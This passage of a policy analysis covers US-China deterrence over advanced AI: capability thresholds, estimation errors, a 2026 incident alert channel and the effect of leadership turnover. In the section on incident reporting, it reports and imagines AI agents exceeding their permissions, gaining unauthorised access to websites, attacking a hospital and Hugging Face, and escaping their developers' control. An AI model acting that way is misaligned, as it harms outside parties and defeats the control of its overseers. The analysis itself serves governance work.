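### Whether deterrence needs a clear threshold

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are cautious about deterrence. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*,

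 deterrence is only a possible alternative to racing, and only if states design it carefully. They also warn that states might start a preventive war if they believed that artificial general intelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else. The motive depends on what states believe, whether or not they are right.

Deterrence seems to need some shared beliefs, although the two governments don't have to agree on everything. Suppose the United States threatened to sabotage any Chinese system that passed a capability level of 60. A Chinese government that saw nothing dangerous about that level might conclude that the United States only wanted to protect its lead. And even if both leaders understood the threat, a laboratory that didn't know about it could cross the threshold by accident.

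Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems to want to test how destructive it would have to be. Laws use vague words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a word like "AGI" would be too vague to serve as a threshold, but they expect continuing talks to make the line clearer. If talks fail, a state can use an early act of sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far.

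Ambiguity would make a cautious rival more careful and a desperate one bolder. Suppose a rival expects sabotage at capability 60 and would accept a 10% chance of provoking it. The rival would stop at about 54 if its estimate had a standard deviation of 5, and at about 45 if the standard deviation were 12. But a rival willing to accept a 70% chance would go further with the larger standard deviation, stopping at about 66 instead of 63.

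Hendrycks and Khoja's examples are also easier to read than a divided state's threshold. Everybody knows that the American president decides whether to use nuclear weapons and that a court decides what is reasonable, so only the position of the line is unclear. China could learn from talks with American officials where they would draw the line on AI, but not whether a company would stop earlier. An early act of sabotage could be just as confusing if the rival couldn't tell whether the president had ordered it or a cyber unit had gone further than he intended.

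A state must also know how far its rival has got, which Jason Ross Arnold thinks is harder than supporters of MAIM admit. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips, computing power and data centres are poor measures of progress because better algorithms can make up for a lack of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 with a model that cost much less than American equivalents. Progress could also come too quickly for spies to notice, or in one of many laboratories they aren't watching. Spying could cause trouble too, since a state can't easily tell whether a foreign agent wants to monitor its project or steal it.

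Arnold worries that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, or that they might miss a new design that mattered much more.

Errors in American estimates of Chinese capability could easily create more uncertainty about when the United States would attack than not knowing who decides. Suppose these errors have a standard deviation of 10 and are independent of the other errors. The variance of the actual Chinese capability at which the United States would attack then rises from about 45 to about 145, and not knowing whether the leader or the planners decide accounts for only 14% of the new total.

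### The incident channel of September 2026

The United States and China have begun setting up a way to talk about AI accidents. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Trump and Xi agreed to a channel at their summit in Washington later that week. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the White House's version, and *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) describes the one-page Chinese statement.

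| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents that require an alert | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who staffs the channel | Not stated | Not stated |

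The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement kept "AI". The difference probably matters little in practice, but it shows how each government can describe the same agreement to suit its domestic audience.

Bessent said more in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. He said the talks were meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He added that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public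 summary didn't mention testing or human authority. A week after the speech, neither government had said publicly what either side should do once it received an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). This concern is close to the fear behind a danger threshold, but Xi named no capability or level of risk.

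The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

VOA notes that no written statement after the meeting included that agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement also concerns what commanders may hand over to AI, not whether developers can keep control of a new model.

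The separate AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. Neither government appears to have announced that it took place. The same report says Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first round in September and officials were preparing the next through the two countries' trade talks. Economic officials can arrange a channel, but they may not know when their own military planners or companies would act. The Geneva talks of 2024 had a similar weakness.

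### Why companies must report to their governments first

A government can't warn a rival about an accident it doesn't know about. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. They could then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government alerts the other. He thought the channel for these alerts would probably also need technical staff.

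Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese investigators might trace the attack to the United States within hours. The company might take nine days to realise its agent was responsible, as OpenAI did after the first attack on Hugging Face. If Chinese officials used the channel to ask about the hospital, American officials might honestly deny involvement, and the denial would look like a lie once the truth came out. If Jervis is right, Chinese officials would already be inclined to think the American government had planned the attack.

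American reporting rules are still weak, since the Super Intelligence Force's October order specified no penalties and California usually allows 15 days for a report. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, but they weren't written for AI systems that escape their developers' control.

The two governments would also have to choose what to report. Triolo suggested that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. By late October, OpenAI alone had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so Triolo's trigger might produce frequent alerts that officials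 learned to ignore. Chan's might produce almost none, and a government would not hear about the minor escapes that could warn of a worse one.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thought that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Such a rule would settle in advance who receives the warning, even if it left open who then decides what to do.

Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. An alert that explained how an agent escaped could also reveal how a company trains its models or where its security is weak. A company that expected its report to reach Beijing might tell Washington as little as the law allowed.

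## How the threshold changes with leaders and governments

Even if a rival learned who decides and where that person would stop, the knowledge could soon be out of date. Leaders lose elections, die, replace their advisers and change their minds. Most research on how these changes affect relations between states is about war, trade and diplomacy, so applying it to AI is an inference.

### Three ways a threshold can move

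A state's threshold can change even when the technology doesn't, most obviously when a new leader takes over. In the invented example, the political leader estimates the risk at 0.25% per point of capability and tolerates a risk of up to 15%, which gives a threshold of 60. A successor who made the same risk estimate but tolerated only 10% would stop at 40, and one who tolerated 20% would continue to 80.

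A leader who stays in office can also take advice from new people or hand the decision to someone else. If the leader moved the decision from the intelligence agency, whose threshold is 50, to the military planners, whose threshold is 70, the state's threshold would rise by 20 points without anyone changing their mind. Foreign analysts may find such changes harder to notice than an election. Under the same president, Jay Clayton has replaced Tulsi Gabbard as Director of National Intelligence and taken charge of the Super Intelligence Force.

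The same leader may also change their mind. In October 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". The next month, a NATO exercise seems to have alarmed some Soviet officials, who feared it was cover for a real attack. In January 1984 Reagan gave an unusually conciliatory speech calling for dialogue with Moscow. The political scientist Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that a new sense of the danger changed his policy more than a year before Mikhail Gorbachev took power. Others think Reagan had always meant to negotiate once he had built up American forces, in which case his threshold may not have moved. A company can also change its position under the same chief executive, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

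### How a succession adds uncertainty

Suppose Chinese analysts know that the American leader's threshold is 60. They see a 50% chance that this leader will stay in office, a 25% chance of a successor at 40 and a 25% chance of a successor at 80. The threshold they should expect is still 60:

0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.25 × 80 = 60

But the variance is now 0.25 × 20² + 0.25 × 20² = 200, so the standard deviation is about 14. If the analysts' estimate of each person's threshold also had a standard deviation of 5, the overall standard deviation would be 15. The analysts would be much less sure of the American threshold even though they expected no change on average.

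Espionage can't remove uncertainty about future leaders. A spy might discover who makes decisions in Washington today, but nobody yet knows who will win the 2028 presidential election. The Constitution bars Trump from being elected again, so the United States should have a new president in January 2029. American analysts don't know when China's leader will change, because no rule determines when Xi Jinping must leave, and he has not publicly named a successor. If he had a 10% chance of leaving each year, he would have about a 27% chance of being gone within three years.

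A new leader's statements may not help much in judging their resolve, meaning their willingness to fight rather than give way. *The Turnover Trap* (Wolford, 2007) models crises between states whose successive leaders may differ in resolve. In the model, only leaders know their own resolve, and how they bargain affects their chances of staying in office. Amanda Licht, a political scientist who later tested the idea with Wolford, told Binghamton University that neither side wants a conflict, but a rival is tempted to press a new leader who may turn out to be weak. A weak new leader fears being found out and so behaves more aggressively than an experienced leader with the same resolve.

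A new president might warn that the United States would sabotage any Chinese AI system that passed a capability level of 40. A president whose real threshold was 80 would have a reason to give the same warning, so China would learn little from it and might build a system at level 45 to test it. If the real threshold was 80, the president would then have to attack a system he or she considered tolerable or show that the warning had been a bluff.

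Wu, Licht and Wolford, in *Same as the Old Boss*, examined strategic rivals from 1918 to 2007 and found that disputes became less likely to escalate the longer a leader had been in office. This might be partly because leaders who handle crises badly lose power early. The researchers expected the early risk to be greatest when a democratic leader has no connection to the predecessor's supporters, or when an autocrat inherits those supporters. The United States could face the first situation if a Democrat succeeds Trump, and China could face the second if Xi's allies choose his heir.

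### Whether a promise belongs to the leader or the state

A rival that wants to rely on an American promise to halt has to judge whether the promise would hold after the president who made it leaves office. In *Punishing the Prince* (2008), McGillivray and Smith argue that states often hold a particular leader, rather than the whole nation, responsible for bad conduct. Their model in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (2000) shows how this could make agreements easier to keep.

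In each round of the model, two states choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 4 and its partner gets 1. When one act of cheating ends cooperation for ever, a state will cooperate only if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one:

(4 − 3) / (4 − 2) = 1/2

McGillivray and Smith then suppose that the partner refuses to deal only with the leader who cheated, and that citizens can replace that leader. Cheating still gains the leader one point, but it now costs the leader the job. If being in office is worth 3 points a round, the leader needs to value the next round only a quarter as much as this one:

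(4 − 3) / (4 − 3 + 3) = 1/4

Replacing a leader who cheated lets cooperation start again, so the citizens benefit as long as they don't lose too much by doing it. If they value each round 0.8 times as much as the one before, they would give up as many as 4 points to replace the leader. Citizens may lose far more than that by removing a dictator, which is why McGillivray and Smith expect quarrels with autocracies to last longer. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in 1999, they quickly offered help to his son Abdullah, although Jordan's policies had hardly changed.

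By this logic, China could refuse to cooperate on AI with a president who had broken a joint halt, then resume cooperation with the next president. But McGillivray and Smith assume the leader alone makes policy, and they leave open what happens if a party or a bureaucracy is responsible. An AI company could break a halt without the president's knowledge. American voters might never hear about a secret training run, or might approve of it if they did. A later version of the model, in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (2005), is closer to these conditions because states can cooperate to different degrees and misread what their partners have done.

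Observers seem to judge a new leader partly by how the state acted under earlier leaders. *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, 2018) reports two survey experiments. In the first, 1,804 Americans recruited online read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. The researchers randomly varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier crises, whether its present leader had been in charge then, how much control the leader had over foreign policy, and which country was stronger. Participants then estimated how likely A was to back down.

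A record of standing firm raised the average estimate that A would do so again from 35% to 80%. The record still raised the estimate by 35 points when a previous leader was responsible for it. Having the same leader throughout strengthened the effect by 16 points if the leader had very little control over foreign policy and by 24 if the leader had complete control. In the second experiment, which described a crisis between the United States and Iran in detail, having the same leader added 5 points when the leader had little influence and 11 when the leader had a lot.

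If these results carry over, a new American president would inherit much of the trust or distrust that earlier presidents earned. But the participants were members of the public judging whether a country would stand firm, not whether it would stop a dangerous project. Renshon and colleagues expect their theory to hold only where observers can see how much influence the leader has. If Chinese officials can't tell whether a president or a company was behind an American halt, they won't know whose reputation should change. The researchers also suggest that a country's reputation should matter more when its leaders resemble one another, for instance because they come from the same educational system. That could apply to China, whose leaders all rise through one party.

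### Why autocracies may change more than democracies

Who put a new leader in power can matter more than the change of leader itself. In *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (2015), the political scientists Michaela Mattes, Brett Ashley Leeds and Royce Carroll studied how countries' votes in the United Nations General Assembly shifted after a change of leader. They compared new leaders who depended on the same social groups as their predecessors with those who depended on different ones. Voting shifted more when the supporting groups had changed, and this effect was stronger in autocracies than in democracies.

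Trade follows a similar pattern. McGillivray and Smith (2004), in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States*, found that trade stayed steady when democracies changed leaders but fell when autocracies did. According to Old Dominion University, DiLorenzo and Rooney found that turnover affected UN votes under a wide range of international conditions, so outside pressure may do little to stop a new leader from changing policy.

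Leeds and Mattes argue in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (2022) that democracies have steadier foreign policies because the way they choose leaders and make policy reduces the incentive and opportunity to change course. In *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (2023), Mattes applies this argument to the United States, arguing that its policy has been fairly consistent despite the differences between Barack Obama, Trump and Joe Biden.

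On this evidence, an American threshold might change less in 2029 than the campaign speeches suggest. China's might change little under a successor backed by Xi's supporters, but a great deal under a leader who came to power by defeating them. UN votes are an imperfect guide, though, because a country's diplomats have voted on many of the same subjects for decades, while neither government has had a policy on losing control of AI long enough to form habits.

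### American policy from 2023 to May 2026

American AI policy has so far been less steady than one would expect from this research. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No known model had used that much computing at the time. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute at about the same time to test advanced models.

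Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office. Three days later he signed another that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to concentrate on demonstrable dangers, to assess foreign AI systems, and to resist foreign regulation that he considered burdensome. The center's daily work changed less than its name and purpose, and it continued to test companies' models.

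These decisions don't reveal either president's danger threshold. Biden's figure of 10²⁶ triggered only a report, and he might have let a company go far beyond it. Still, a foreign analyst could reasonably conclude that Trump wanted less information about the danger, and a leader with less information may take longer to learn that a model has reached the threshold. The reversals also fit Leeds and Mattes' explanation better than they first appear to, because Congress had not written the reporting rule or the institute into law, so Trump didn't need its consent to change them.

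Talks with China stopped as well. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's team during the transition to continue the dialogue begun in Geneva. He said the new administration was "far more laissez-faire" and didn't seem particularly interested. Sullivan was defending his own policy, but no such talks are known to have taken place in Trump's first year back in office.

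In May 2026 the same administration returned to the idea. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a new Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities, had led them to quietly discuss reviving plans for an emergency channel before Trump's visit to China. Sullivan said the administration's attitude had changed within a few weeks. One senior official said the channel's form was still undecided. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. The proposal later became the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September.

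An election therefore can't explain why the administration became more interested in talking. But its greater interest may not reflect a change in anyone's threshold. A leader whose threshold is 60 might see no need for a channel when the best model is at 30 and a pressing need when it reaches 50. Or the leader might have concluded from Mythos that each point of capability was more dangerous than it had seemed. If the leader's estimate of the risk rose from 0.25% to 0.3% per point, the threshold would fall from 60 to 50. In either case, the leader would now want to talk. Officials were worried mainly about what people could do with Mythos, so they might also have wanted a channel without thinking any differently about losing control.

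### What a rival may do when it expects a change

A state that dislikes the policy of a rival's leader may wait for a new leader with a better one. The political scientist Robert Schub argued in 2020 that the prospect of a new leader can make peace more likely. His argument starts from the cost of peace, as The World's *The leftovers* (2021) explains. A state that has to keep spending to deter a rival may be tempted to attack and end the expense. If the rival might soon have a different leader, the state has a reason to bear the expense for longer.

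To see why, take a state that would spend 6 units a year for 20 years guarding against a rival's AI project, or 120 in all. If sabotage would cost 100 and end the problem, sabotage looks cheaper. Now suppose the rival will have a new leader in a year, who is equally likely to reduce the annual cost to 2 or raise it to 10. The average is still 6. But the state could wait, then live with the friendlier leader for 19 years at a cost of 38, or attack under the more threatening one at a cost of 100. Waiting would cost

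6 + 0.5 × 38 + 0.5 × 100 = 75

Schub's conclusion likewise doesn't depend on the costs being expected to fall. He tested it on pairs of rival states, using military spending to measure the cost of peace. According to *When Leadership Uncertainty Encourages Peace*, a summary of his article, states locked into a costly peace were more likely to attack when the adversary was unlikely to get a new leader.

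Waiting is less attractive if the chance to act could disappear. If the rival's data centres became impossible to attack within the year, the state would face a loss of 190 under the more threatening leader. The expected loss from waiting would then rise to 120, and immediate sabotage would again bring the smaller loss. AI could advance a long way before the next American presidential term begins in January 2029, so China might think waiting is too risky.

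A rival that expects a more hostile leader has a reason to hurry. A Chinese project at capability 50 would be safe from an American leader who attacks at 60. But in the succession example, there is a 25% chance that the next leader attacks at 40, and the project would already be past that threshold when they took office. China could cut the project back before then, but it could also use the remaining months to protect its data centres or finish sooner. American analysts might mistake that rush for a bid for dominance.

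An outgoing leader might also act early. A leader with a threshold of 60 who expected their successor's to be 80 might sabotage a Chinese project when the danger reached 55, because they thought the successor would let it go too far. The leader's usual threshold would then be a poor guide to their actions in the last months in office.

A rival might instead ask for a commitment that binds the next leader. *A certain gamble* (2023) argues that only changes to a rival's governing institutions, not to its leaders' preferences, should end a rivalry. Iran's experience shows why a president's word may not be enough. In 2015 Obama agreed to lift sanctions if Iran limited its nuclear programme, but he didn't submit the agreement to the Senate as a treaty. Trump withdrew in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

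### What could hold a threshold in place

Congress could put a threshold into law. In the succession example, a law that required American training to stop at 60 would leave a cautious successor free to stop at 40 but would prevent a less cautious one from continuing to 80. The expected threshold would fall from 60 to 55 and the standard deviation from 14 to about 9. A new president could not repeal the law without Congress, but might be able to ignore it. In 2024 Congress voted to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. Trump then repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it while he sought a sale.

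A treaty with China would be harder to make than an executive agreement, since two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it. It might last longer, but a president could still withdraw from it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences for 30 years, until George W. Bush withdrew in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. A similar notice period would at least warn China that the American threshold was about to change, and it would also give both sides six months to prepare for a race.

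An independent agency could prevent a new leader from controlling the judgement if the leader couldn't dismiss its members. That protection has weakened. US law allows a president to remove a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only for reasons such as neglect of duty, but in June 2025 Trump dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause. An AI regulator would need protection that courts would enforce, and staff who could assess a training run without relying on the company.

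Technical verification means using inspectors, sensors or records from AI chips to check what a developer is doing. It can't stop a leader from choosing a new threshold, but it could quickly show a rival that training had passed the agreed limit. When Iran began to exceed the limits of the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2019, inspectors could report how much uranium it had enriched and to what level. Verifying an AI halt would be harder, partly because capability, unlike uranium, can't be weighed. Chips that worked together in large numbers only with both governments' permission would make a breach slower as well as more visible, but no such system is in place.

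A country that fixes a threshold early may also get it wrong. Biden's order used computing power as a stand-in for capability. By a common rule of thumb, DeepSeek's published figures for the model it released in December 2024 imply about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the amount that would have triggered a report. Yet that model and the reasoning system built on it were good enough to surprise American policymakers. The order partly allowed for this problem by requiring the Commerce Department to regularly update the definition of which models had to be reported.

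In the invented example, a law might fix the threshold at the leader's 60. If better safeguards later reduced the risk to 0.15% per point, the leader's tolerance of 15% would allow training up to 100, and the law would needlessly hold back useful work. If tests instead showed a risk of 0.5% per point, training should have stopped at 30, but a company at 50 would still be obeying the law.

Congress could avoid some of these errors by fixing the 15% tolerance and leaving a regulator to update the risk estimate. A new president could then move the threshold without changing the law, by appointing a regulator who thought the technology safer. To make that harder, Congress could let the regulator lower the capability limit at once but require a new law to raise it. This would restrain a reckless new president, but if the limit proved too strict, American companies might have to wait years for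 Congress to raise it while Chinese developers carried on.
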